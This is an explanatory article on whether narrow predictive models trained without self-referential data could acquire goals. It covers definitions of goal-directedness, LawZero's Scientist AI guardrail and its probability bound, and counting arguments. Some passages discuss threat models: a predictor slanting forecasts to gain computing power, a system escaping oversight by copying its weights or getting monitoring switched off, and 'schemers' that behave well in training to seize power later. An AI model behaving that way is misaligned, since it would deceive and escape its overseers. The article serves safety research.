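# Does goal-directed behaviour emerge by default in narrow predictive models trained without data about themselves?

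## What are a narrow predictive model, self-referential data and goal-directed behaviour?

A predictive model, or predictor, is a computer program that assigns probabilities to data it has not received, based on data it has. Weather services use predictors to forecast rain, biologists use them to work out the shapes of proteins, and some predictors guess the next move in a chess game. Most of the strongest today are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training finds weights that predict well, and engineers often only partly understand how the finished network makes its predictions.

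AI safety researchers disagree, partly over terminology, about whether training could also give a narrow predictive model goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that a system's designers never specified. They trace it to training on human writing, which may lead a model to imitate human drives, and to training that rewards a model for the effects of its outputs on people. A model that learns only from air pressure and wind has neither source. Some researchers think such a model is very unlikely to pursue a goal, because goal-directed models make up a tiny share of all possible models. Others answer that training is a search, and that searches find rare things.

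### Training a predictor

Take a model that forecasts whether it will rain at one airport tomorrow. Its data are forty years of daily measurements from the surrounding region (pressure, temperature, humidity, wind), together with a record of whether rain fell the next day. For each past day the training procedure feeds in the measurements, holds back the next day's result, which is the target, and compares the model's probability with what happened. The comparison yields a number called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result:

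loss = −ln q(what happened)

If it rains, a 70% forecast of rain gives a loss of 0.36, and a 10% forecast gives a loss of 2.30. Suppose that rain follows 30% of the days with a certain pattern of measurements. Forecasting 30% on all those days gives an average loss of 0.61 a day, compared with 0.69 for forecasting 50% and 0.76 for forecasting 10%. The average loss is always lowest when the forecast matches the true frequency, so a model lowers its loss by giving accurate probabilities.

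The weights start at random values. For a batch of days, calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the average loss, and the procedure moves all the weights a little way in that direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the average loss and η for the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and training repeats it many thousands of times. The engineers then test the model on years they kept out of training, because it could achieve a low loss on the training years by memorising them.

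A predictive model is narrow if both its training data and the questions people ask it come from one limited domain. A narrow model may still forecast better than any human. "By default" means under the ordinary training just described, in which nobody tries to create goals or prevent them. The question therefore excludes reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well its actions turn out. It also excludes the Scientist AI, a predictor that Bengio's research organisation LawZero is developing, because its designers restrict the data and training to keep goals from forming. Research on either can still provide indirect evidence.

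### Data about the model itself

Self-referential data describe or record the model itself, its outputs, its training, or AI systems like it. There are four kinds, and three of them could end up in the airport model's data without anyone intending it.

- Text about AI: news stories, research papers and fiction that describe what such systems are and do. Language models learn from a great deal of this. A weather archive has no sentences in it.
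- Records of the model's own outputs. If the airport logs each forecast, and engineers later retrain the model on the log, then its past outputs are among its new inputs.
- Information about its training, such as a data field that marks whether an input comes from the archive or from live use.
- Information about its users: who receives the forecast and what they do with it. A column of cancelled flights would count, if the airline cancels flights when the model forecasts storms.

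Text about AI is easy to spot and remove, but the other three kinds of self-referential data can look like ordinary numbers, so a dataset that seems purely meteorological may contain some. All four kinds are properties of the data, whereas situational awareness is a property of the model: its knowledge of what it is, how it is trained and when it is in use. A capable model might infer some of this from indirect traces.

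### Representing a goal, searching, and steering

People often confuse three different things when they discuss goals in predictors. A model that predicts the next move in human chess games illustrates the differences.

To predict well, the model may need an internal record of the fact that White is trying to trap the black queen. That is a representation of somebody else's goal. Bengio and colleagues draw their central distinction here, between predicting what agents will do and being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. A forecast that White will attack is a statement about White. (Whether learning to predict agents can turn a model into one is a question chiefly about language models.)

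The model might also contain an inner search, a computation that compares candidate answers or plans against a criterion. For example, it might rank several replies for Black and use the ranking to make its prediction, and the criterion could be entirely about the board. Researchers call a model built around such a computation a mesa-optimiser.

Steering means choosing outputs for their effects on the world rather than their accuracy. The airport model would be steering if it overstated the chance of storms because warnings empty the runway, but not if it did so because of a faulty humidity sensor, even though the runway would empty in both cases. A narrow predictor outputs only probabilities, so any goal-directed behaviour in it would have to take the form of steering.

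Representing a plan, searching over actions and steering towards an outcome each need separate evidence. Researchers who decode White's plan from the internals of a chess model have shown that the model represents a plan, but not that it searches. Evidence of search would not show steering either. A route planner compares thousands of routes and displays the best one, but does nothing to make the driver take it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* that searching over actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a goal. A program that searches for actions whose names begin with the letter A has no goal in any interesting sense, while many people pursue goals without an explicit goal in the brain that they consult when choosing.

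### What makes behaviour goal-directed

Goal-directed behaviour reliably brings about some outcome across varied circumstances and adapts when obstacles arise. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) illustrates this with football, where the ball may start anywhere in the stadium but the players keep getting it into the same net. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes it more simply as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. These descriptions roughly agree, but more specific criteria vary. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, divides goal-directed behaviour into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation. The account of intentionality it reports comes partly from American case law.

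Economists have a tidier idea to offer. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, higher for better, and one might call a system goal-directed if it acts as if it were maximising some utility function. Shah's objection is that everything passes. Write down what the system does after each possible history h, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system in fact takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

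The system now earns the highest possible utility at every step, whatever it does. By this standard, a robot that twitches at random and a stone are both perfect utility maximisers. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts the argument as technically sound but argues that Shah overlooks an important link between coherent choice and goals.

The utility function was copied from the behaviour, so it predicts nothing new. Shah's alternative is to ask whether knowing a system's goal helps predict what it will do in new situations. For example, two programs might both play perfect tic-tac-toe, one by searching through the possible continuations and the other by looking up each position in a huge table. They play identically until the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the lookup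 program keeps making three in a row and loses. Knowing the goal "win" helps an observer predict how the searching program will play under the new rules, but doesn't help with the lookup program.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a system either as a "device", by its mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", by the function it optimises. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is, given the system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does.

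The calculation begins with a diagram of what causes what. The investigator picks one variable as the decision and another as the target, and proposes a utility function over the target. Next comes a family of imaginary systems that pursue this utility with every possible degree of competence and are otherwise as random as they can be, which is where "maximum entropy" comes in. For a single decision they choose option d in situation s with probability

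π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s])

where β sets the competence: zero gives random choice and infinity gives perfect choice. The score is the predictive success of the best-fitting member of the family, minus that of a blind guess among the n options:

MEG = max_β E[ln π_β(d | s)] − ln(1/n)

In the running example, a mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2. The average log-probability of its choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the score is the difference, 0.19. The score would be zero if the mouse chose at random and 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, if it always went towards the cheese.

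A predictor's goal-directedness score depends on the choice of target. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any utility it cannot affect, so the airport model cannot be goal-directed towards tomorrow's rain. But every deterministic system gets the maximum score with respect to its own outputs, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the outputs out of the target.

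MEG can give a full score to a model that may only be forecasting. Suppose that storms come on half of all days, that a model forecasts them perfectly, and that a harbour closes exactly when the model warns of one. If the target is "the harbour is shut in storms and open in calm", the case has the same structure as the mouse and the cheese, and the model scores the full 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG covers only the circumstances in which the system was observed, and suggest that interventions might separate real goals from accidental ones. In this case, the harbour master could be told to open the gates on a warning and shut them otherwise. An accurate forecaster would go on warning of storms, whereas a model that was trying to keep ships safe would, once it knew about the change, start giving its warnings on calm days instead.

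*Discovering Agents* (2022) uses this kind of test to define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if suitably informed that its actions now had different consequences. An existing thermostat fails because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if the heater had been rewired so that "on" cooled the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Likewise, a game-playing network that is frozen after training fails, but the reinforcement learning that produced it passes.

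LawZero's *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines agency by three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained on log-likelihood, which is equivalent to the cross-entropy loss above, lacks it because its objective depends only on the observations. Doubling the weight of one class would give the classifier a preference.

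The last example shows how far this definition is from the behavioural one. If the airport model is trained with rainy days counted twice, it will forecast about a 46% chance of rain where the true chance is 30%. The objective favours one kind of error over another, but the model does not bring anything about or adapt to obstacles. A larger difficulty is that the training code shows whether an objective contains a preference, while the dispute about narrow predictors is over whether a network might acquire a goal that its objective does not contain. Fornasiere and colleagues recognise this, and say their design has to prevent the model from acquiring new goals during training.

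### Looking inside

If behaviour is ambiguous and the objective is distinct from the network, we can still look for evidence of goals in the network's internal state. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with behavioural tests. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, had to walk through grid mazes to a marked square. It chose an optimal step 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest, and rotating or reflecting the maze made no significant difference. A useless key distracted the model, and 75% of its steps off the best path went towards the key.

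Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input, to reconstruct the model's own map of the maze. The better probe labelled about 70% of the squares correctly. Of the steps that were wrong in the real maze, 58% on average were right on the reconstructed map, which they take as a sign that many of the failures came from a poor map rather than a missing goal. However, two of the four directions are often optimal in an open grid, so some wrong steps will be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Altering the internal activity at single layers did not reliably change the model's steps, so it is still unclear whether the model uses this map to choose them. The prompt also gave the model its goal, so the study is more a test of the method than evidence about goals that nobody specified. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for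 Superintelligence* also proposes intervening on systems, to distinguish those that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores one.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, which use a running network's activity and did recover information. Their stronger argument is that the same behaviour fits goals of different granularity. The mouse could be pursuing this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Each goal fits what it has done so far, and an investigator has to pick one before measuring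 anything. In their view, a score expresses only how well a chosen formal model fits a system.

### A thermostat, a chess engine and a weather model

The table applies the definitions to three systems. The assessment of the thermostat comes from *Discovering Agents*, and that of the chess engine from Fornasiere and colleagues. Most of the other entries come from applying the stated criteria.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Chess engine | Weather model |
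|---|---|---|---|
| Some utility function fits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High MEG score | Yes, towards room temperature | Yes, towards winning | Zero towards the weather; possibly high towards whatever people decide by its forecasts |
| Adapts if its actions have new consequences | No, unless one includes the design process | Yes if it searches using the new rules; no if it is a frozen table of moves | No, if it only forecasts accurately |
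| Prefers one outcome (LawZero) | Arguably, with one affordance and hardly any intelligence | Yes | No under plain cross-entropy; yes if one result has extra weight |
| Reliable and adaptive (the behavioural definition) | Weakly: it makes up for an open window but not for a rewired heater | Yes, within the game | Depends on how the trained network behaves when circumstances change |

Whether we call the thermostat goal-directed matters little, but for the weather model the choice of definition decides what would count as evidence. Under LawZero's criterion, reading the loss function is enough to classify the objective. Under MEG, an honest forecaster whose users follow its forecasts can appear to have the goal of protecting ships. Under the behavioural definition, as under the test in *Discovering Agents*, the answer depends on how the trained network behaves when conditions change, and a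 good record on past weather does not reveal that.

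## Why might goal-directed models be a tiny fraction of all possible models?

Reaching a difficult goal takes many choices that fit together, and choices made at random almost never do. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a conference talk, illustrated this with the board game Go. (ELK, short for eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Against a reasonable opponent, perhaps one move in a hundred is good, and a win takes about a hundred good moves. A player who picks every move at random then wins with probability

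(1/100)^100 = 10^−200

Bengio uses the logarithm of this number as a score of agency. With the sign reversed, it is 664 bits, roughly the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out a winning line of play. The laws of physics score zero because they have no preferred outcome. A system that reaches its goal despite bad luck and determined opponents scores high. Each additional bit halves the share of random policies that do as well. Bengio concludes that predictors that slant their forecasts to get something difficult from people, such as more computing power, are an exponentially small fraction of all possible predictors.

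The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had counted bits in much the same way in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), using a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, someone achieves the second best of eight outcomes. A random pick would do at least as well a quarter of the time, so this counts as two bits of optimisation.

The outcomes have to be ranked before anyone observes the behaviour. If every turn in Go offers a hundred legal moves, any particular sequence of a hundred moves chosen at random has a probability of 10^−200, even if it loses. An observer who chose the goal after watching the game could therefore credit any player with 664 bits of optimisation. (Shah's made-up utility function, which fits whatever a system does, exploits the same loophole.) Many goals can still be fixed in advance, and the shares of models that pursue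 each one add up. But the list would have to be very long to matter. With 10^50 goals, each as hard as winning at Go, the total share would be at most 10^−150.

Go programs beat the best human players because their training rewarded them for winning. Bengio and colleagues compare a hard outcome to a needle in a haystack, which a search finds reliably only if something signals that it is getting closer. They argue that accidental goals are unlikely because goal-directed predictors are rare and nothing in the training guides the search towards them. Critics dispute that being rare makes such predictors unlikely to emerge, but the claim that they are rare also needs an argument.

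### Scientist AI and its guardrail

The formal version of the argument is about Scientist AI. Its core is a Predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 0.05 probability of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Before training, LawZero would relabel most claims in the data as things that a particular source said. Training is then meant to make the Predictor return the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from the data and a broad set of starting assumptions. A second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates the probability that each is true. Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, controls what the system releases.

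The scaffold makes that decision using a guardrail, which is the same Predictor given a different query. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing this number, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm if the user receives it and if the user does not. The first probability is 30%, which is far too high, so the scaffold withholds the prediction.

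A dangerous answer is therefore released only if the Predictor also underestimates the danger. A harm that takes many steps would require it to do so repeatedly, with errors that fit together. The argument that goal-directed models are rare depends on this requirement.

### Comparing models that have the same loss

A network with random weights is harmless because it can't do anything well. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the training of Scientist AI as a path from this starting point, which lacks both intelligence and coherent goals, to an idealised scientist whose only aim is to understand. The endpoint is also safe if the idealisation holds. The theorem covers the imperfect models in between, at every step of training.

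Bengio and colleagues first define which predictors are dangerous. The designers choose a harmful event H and a threshold, A_safe. A guarded predictor belongs to the dangerous set if it raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with a system that never answers. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of H, so raising p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, for example, increases them by 2.3. These probabilities come from the ideal posterior, so a hazard with no evidence in the data does not count.

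We next sort all possible models by their loss, which here measures how far a model's answers are from the posterior. A loss band is the set of all models whose loss falls in one narrow interval. The models in a band are about equally accurate, so we can compare how dangerous they are separately from how competent they are.

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous models in any band under the initialisation distribution, which is the probability distribution over models that the random starting weights produce.
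- C_bad is a cap on how far training can raise that fraction. If one in a million models in a band is dangerous at initialisation, and C_bad is 10, then at most ten in a million of the trained models in that band are dangerous.

The theorem states that, at any training step t,

P_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof is short. Every model lies in exactly one band B, so the probability of a dangerous model is a sum over bands:

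P_t(dangerous) = Σ_B P_t(dangerous | B) · P_t(B)

By the definition of C_bad, training has multiplied the dangerous fraction of each band by at most that factor, and by the definition of R_shell, no band started with a larger fraction than R_shell. Hence

P_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell · Σ_B P_t(B) = C_bad · R_shell

because the probabilities of the bands add up to one.

For example, suppose that at initialisation one model in a million is dangerous in the high-loss band, three in a million in the medium-loss band and two in a million in the low-loss band. R_shell is then three in a million. If C_bad is 10, the theorem caps the probability of a dangerous model at 30 in a million. If training ends in the high band 5% of the time, the medium band 15% and the low band 80%, the sum gives a tighter limit of 21 in a million.

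The proof does not depend on language, harm or guardrails, so it holds for any property a model might have, including steering. How much the theorem rules out depends on the sizes of C_bad and R_shell, and if C_bad is as large as 1/R_shell, it rules out nothing. Bengio and colleagues accept this, calling the theorem algebraic once one assumes the cap on training.

According to the paper, C_bad should be small because training receives no information about what a model's predictions would cause. Training could therefore favour the dangerous models in a band only through an accidental correlation with something it does respond to. Before the paper came out, Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that injecting noise into the training procedure is one of the properties that secure the guarantee. The paper makes the weaker claim that noise may reduce the concentration of dangerous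 models, and says this effect still needs theoretical and experimental study.

R_shell is hard to measure. Trained models end up in low-loss bands, but random networks predict so badly that almost none fall there, so engineers can't estimate the dangerous fraction in those bands by drawing random networks and counting. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many models, then searching the narrow bands where they cluster for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute their claim that R_shell is small. Even if the search found none, the claim could still be false, because the search might have missed them.

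### The geometry of a loss band

An appendix to the paper replaces the two quantities with a more detailed estimate for each band. The probability that a trained model in band B is dangerous is at most

exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + ln N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B]

The last term makes the probability small, and the other three work against it.

- d_B Ψ_B measures how sparse dangerous models are under a neutral distribution, one that favours no part of the band. Here d_B is the number of independent ways in which models in the band can differ, which the paper takes to be roughly the number of possible queries. Ψ_B is the amount of rarity that each of these dimensions contributes.
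- N_H(B) is the number of different patterns of error that would bring about the harm. A harm with a thousand separate routes to it adds ln 1,000, or 6.9.
- K_B^μ corrects for the fact that real starting weights are not neutral. The correction can be favourable. A dangerous predictor has to give harmful events very low probabilities, and engineers can initialise a network so that its first answers are all near 50%.
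- K_B(t) measures how well the things that training responds to, such as gradients and the curvature of the loss, could pick out the dangerous models by accident. If one model in a million is dangerous in the band as a whole, but one in a thousand among those with some particular curvature, this term is at least 6.9.

Bengio and colleagues expect the number of error patterns and the accidental signal to grow with m, the number of separate errors that the harm requires. The sparsity term grows with d, the number of possible queries, which is vastly larger than m for a system that answers questions in ordinary language. If they are right, the sparsity term far outweighs the other two.

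They work out the simplest case exactly. Describe each model by its deviations from the posterior, with one number for each of d queries. If the loss treats all queries alike, the models with a given loss form the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, and the neutral distribution spreads evenly over it. Suppose that m of the d directions matter for the harm. Let v be the share of a model's total squared deviation that lies in those m directions. On average this share is m/d, and a model is dangerous when the share is much larger, so that its errors are concentrated where the harm needs them. The probability of a share of at least v is no more than

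exp[−(d/2) · D(v ‖ m/d)], where D(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Take d = 10,000 queries, of which m = 100 matter, so that the average share is 1%. Let a model be dangerous if the share reaches v = 0.1. Then

D(0.1 ‖ 0.01) = 0.1 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) = 0.2303 − 0.0858 = 0.1445

Multiplying by d/2 = 5,000 gives 722, so the dangerous fraction is at most about e^−722, or 10^−314. Even if each of the three opposing terms were as large as m, together they would add 300 to the exponent, and the bound would be e^−422, or 10^−183.

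These numbers are so small because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Random deviations spread very evenly over thousands of directions, so any given 1% of the directions hardly ever receives ten times its expected share. But the bound depends strongly on the threshold. If a share of 2% were enough for danger, the bound would be about three in a billion, which is still small but more than 300 orders of magnitude larger.

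The bound is also sensitive to the shape of the band. Real loss functions have flat directions, along which a model can change a lot with little effect on its loss, and models in a band spread out furthest along these directions. If the harmful errors lie in flat directions, their average share could be far above m/d. In the example, an average share of 10% would raise the bound to one, leaving no guarantee. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and they require training to include a reasonable proportion of questions about harm so that errors on them show up in the loss.

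### Ten thousand errors

The paper's most striking number comes from an imaginary mental-health chatbot. Scientist AI serves as its guardrail, and the harm H is severe damage to the mental health of many users who were healthy to begin with. This would take a long campaign of gradual influence, and at each step the guardrail would have to judge a harmful reply safe. Suppose that there are 100 such critical replies for each of 100 users, and that one model in a hundred makes any given one of the errors. If the errors are independent, the fraction of models that make all of them is

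(10^−2)^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues warn that this is only an illustration. The 1% is arbitrary, and the theorem does not assume independence, because R_shell is by definition the fraction of models that produce the whole pattern.

The figure of 10^−20,000 assumes that errors are independent, but all of a network's answers come from the same weights, so its errors tend to occur together. A guardrail that had learned too narrow a meaning of "harm" might misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If the errors always occurred together, the fraction would be 1 in 100. The true fraction presumably lies somewhere between the two, but nobody knows where, and the range runs from routine to practically impossible. The Go calculation has the same weakness, since it describes a player who picks each move separately at random, rather than a randomly chosen network that plays all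 hundred moves.

A systematic misreading that happened to favour H would belong to the dangerous set, but the paper argues that the Predictor also has to answer consistently when people rephrase a question or ask about its implications or its opposite. A misreading broad enough to allow the whole campaign would probably cause contradictions elsewhere, which would raise the loss and put the model in a different band. This is plausible for a predictor that answers questions about everything, but the paper only argues that training ought to penalise such misreadings and includes no measurements.

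### What the theorem covers

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything that a randomly initialised network could do only with incredible luck. It therefore covers only harms that require many errors that fit together, or a few very large ones. The paper's examples are a system that escapes human oversight, perhaps by copying its weights to an outside server, and one that gathers money, computing power or political influence for itself or someone else. The theorem does not cover a single bad answer that kills someone, or deliberate misuse by people.

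The guarantee also requires the ideal posterior itself to be safe behind the guardrail. The guardrail's rule for individual answers doesn't ensure this, because many answers that each add a little risk could add up to a lot. Training must also start from random weights. Bengio said in the interview that fine-tuning an existing language model would forfeit the guarantee, though he thinks the result would probably be fine. R_shell describes the models that training starts from, and a language model may already have absorbed human goals. The paper gives what it calls a structural argument that R_shell is small, but states that nobody has yet established this formally for a specific scenario. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

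Being dangerous is also different from having a goal. The dangerous set would exclude a predictor that skilfully pursued a harmless goal, but include one that had no goal and caused a catastrophe through a widespread misunderstanding. Bengio and colleagues propose a statistical link between danger and goals. They treat reliably producing an outcome that undirected behaviour would almost never reach as the recognisable sign of intention. This is close to the behavioural definition of a goal, but it does not require adapting when obstacles arise.

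### A narrow model

The proof works for any property, so we can apply it to the airport's rain model by replacing "dangerous" with "steers towards some outcome". We then need to work out how this substitution affects the sizes of the terms.

The rain model makes only one kind of forecast, but for many possible days. Ten weather stations that each report four measurements, each on a scale of 100 levels, can produce 100^40 = 10^80 inputs. If every input counts as a query, d is still enormous. However, similar days get similar forecasts, so the model's errors can't vary independently from one input to the next, and the effective number of dimensions may be small. This makes a large difference in the sphere calculation, because the exponent is proportional to d when the shares stay the same. With d = 100 and m = 1, the bound is only about 1 in 1,400.

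A narrow model may also need fewer errors to bring about a particular outcome. If the airport closes its runway whenever the forecast exceeds 50%, a single false alarm will close it. The theorem deliberately excludes outcomes this easy to reach by chance. The rain model also has no guardrail, because it can't answer questions about harm. A harmful pattern of forecasts therefore wouldn't need the second set of errors it would need to get past Scientist AI's guardrail.

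Some of the rarity returns when outcomes are harder to bring about. Suppose a steering model had to give false alarms on ten particular days of the year to cancel ten particular flights. There are about 10^19 ways to place ten false alarms among 365 days, so a model that placed them at random would choose the right days with a probability of 10^−19. That is 63 bits on Bengio's scale, about a tenth of the score for winning at Go.

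This calculation again treats the errors as independent. If the ten days happened to be the most humid of the year, a single oversized weight on humidity, which is a common kind of fault, could produce all ten alarms. This would not be steering, because the model would keep raising alarms on humid days even if the airline stopped cancelling flights in response. For the model to adapt, its forecasts would have to depend on what the airline does, and a frozen model that receives only pressure, temperature, humidity and wind has no direct way to detect the change. So most patterns that a small network could easily acquire by accident are not goal-directed, and the adaptive ones need information that the model may not have. For a narrow model, this seems a better reason than the size of d to expect goals to be rare.

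A narrow model's lack of power also limits the danger. Bengio and colleagues note that if a predictor's outputs cannot influence the harmful event, the dangerous set is empty, whatever one assumes about training. A rain forecast has no obvious way to copy a network's weights to another server or persuade engineers to switch off their monitoring. Fornasiere and colleagues make the more general point that even a highly intelligent, goal-directed system cannot affect the world if it has no affordances. An empty dangerous set therefore shows that a model cannot cause a certain kind of harm, but the model could still be goal-directed, with something inside it searching for a way to cause that harm.

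The claim that goal-directed models are rare would also be easiest to test on narrow models. Engineers can train thousands of small forecasters, group them by loss, and count how many change their forecasts when the consequences of those forecasts change. With language-based predictors that have billions of weights, each model counted would need its own full training run.

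## Does a small fraction mean that training is unlikely to find them?

Accurate predictors are also a tiny fraction of all possible models, yet training finds them. A program that labels 1,000 photographs "cat" or "dog" at random has a probability of 2^−1,000, or about 10^−301, of getting them all right. That is nearly as small as the 10^−314 in the sphere calculation, but engineers routinely train networks that fit much larger sets of examples almost without error.

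In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the probability that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like the trained version of Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They got about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The true probability may be higher, because their method tends to give lower bounds. Many other networks would also predict text as well as Pythia does, so the chance of drawing some equally good model is higher still, but it is far too small for anyone to ever get one by drawing at random.

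Training succeeds because the loss shows which changes help. A lock with 1,000 switches that opens for only one setting would take about 2^999 attempts on average to open without feedback. Adding a dial that shows how many switches are right would leave the correct setting just as rare, but anyone could then open the lock in about 1,000 attempts by flipping the switches one at a time and undoing each flip that lowers the number.

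A small fraction of models has a small probability of being found only if nothing in training favours them. Bengio and colleagues make this claim about dangerous predictors that have the same loss as harmless ones, but training can be far more likely to find one model than another with the same loss.

### Counting functions and counting weights

A small experiment shows how large the difference can be. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions that take seven binary digits and return one. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions. After the networks have seen the correct outputs for 64 of the inputs, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) still fit those outputs perfectly.

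On any of the other 64 inputs, exactly half of these functions output 0 and half output 1. Choosing among them uniformly at random is therefore no better than guessing, and only about one function in 220 billion gets at least 58 of the 64 right. If training chose functions this way, networks would learn nothing beyond their examples. But networks with ordinary settings generalise well when the target function is simple.

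Counting functions is misleading because training adjusts weights, and some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others. Suppose that a network's weights hold 1,000 bits, and that a function fixes as many of them as its shortest description requires, leaving the rest free. A rule with a 50-bit description leaves 950 bits free, so 2^950 settings produce it. A function that memorises the 64 labels and gives arbitrary answers elsewhere needs 128 bits, so 2^872 settings produce it. There are 2^64 such functions, with 2^936 settings between them. The simple rule therefore has 2^14, or about 16,000, times as many settings as all of them combined. It would lose this advantage if its description were longer than 64 bits, the number of labels it has to fit.

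Real networks behave roughly like this. Valle-Pérez and colleagues had already found, in work that Mingard and colleagues build on, that the probability of getting a function f from random weights obeys

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where a and b are constants and K(f) is the function's complexity, measured by how far a compression program can shorten the list of its 128 answers. This is simplicity bias. The number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K, so if the probability of each one falls as 2^−K, the two cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. Mingard and colleagues observed a nearly flat distribution of this kind. Under a uniform choice, by contrast, functions 100 bits simpler than the maximum would have a total probability of about 4 × 10^−31.

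They then weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that together they had most of the probability. Networks with the original bias and networks with the weaker one both fitted their 64 training examples perfectly. On the other 64, the networks with the weaker bias made significantly more mistakes when the target was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. The probability of getting a function with a given property therefore depends both on how many functions have the property and on how probable each one is.

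### The same argument for the opposite conclusion

A counting argument uses the number of possible models of some kind to infer how likely training is to produce one. Bengio uses a counting argument to argue that accidental goals are unlikely, but others have used counting arguments to conclude that most models that do well in training have bad goals. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses "schemers", which behave well during training in order to gain power later. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes two versions of the argument from Carlsmith's report.

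In the strict version, a model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well is a means to all of them. More high-scoring models are therefore schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith finds the hazy version more compelling. Its only premise is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

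Belrose and Pope apply the counting argument about schemers to models that overfit, meaning models that fit their training examples but fail on new ones. A model that generalises has to implement a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on new inputs. There are more ways to overfit, so by this argument training should produce models that overfit. In one experiment they cite, a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition generalised, even though about 10^430,096,561 functions fit those examples and the share that also gets most other sums right is too small for standard software to compute. By the same reasoning, larger networks should do worse because they can express more functions, but they usually do better.

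They argue that both arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. The results depend on how one describes the possibilities, because "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the process for picking. For example, the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle.

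Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has made counting arguments himself, replied that the overfitting version predicts overfitting because it wrongly counts functions. It should count the programs or weight settings that implement those functions, which does not lead to that prediction, as in the 1,000-bit example above. Hubinger also conceded that nobody understands the weight settings of real networks well enough to do this count for goals.

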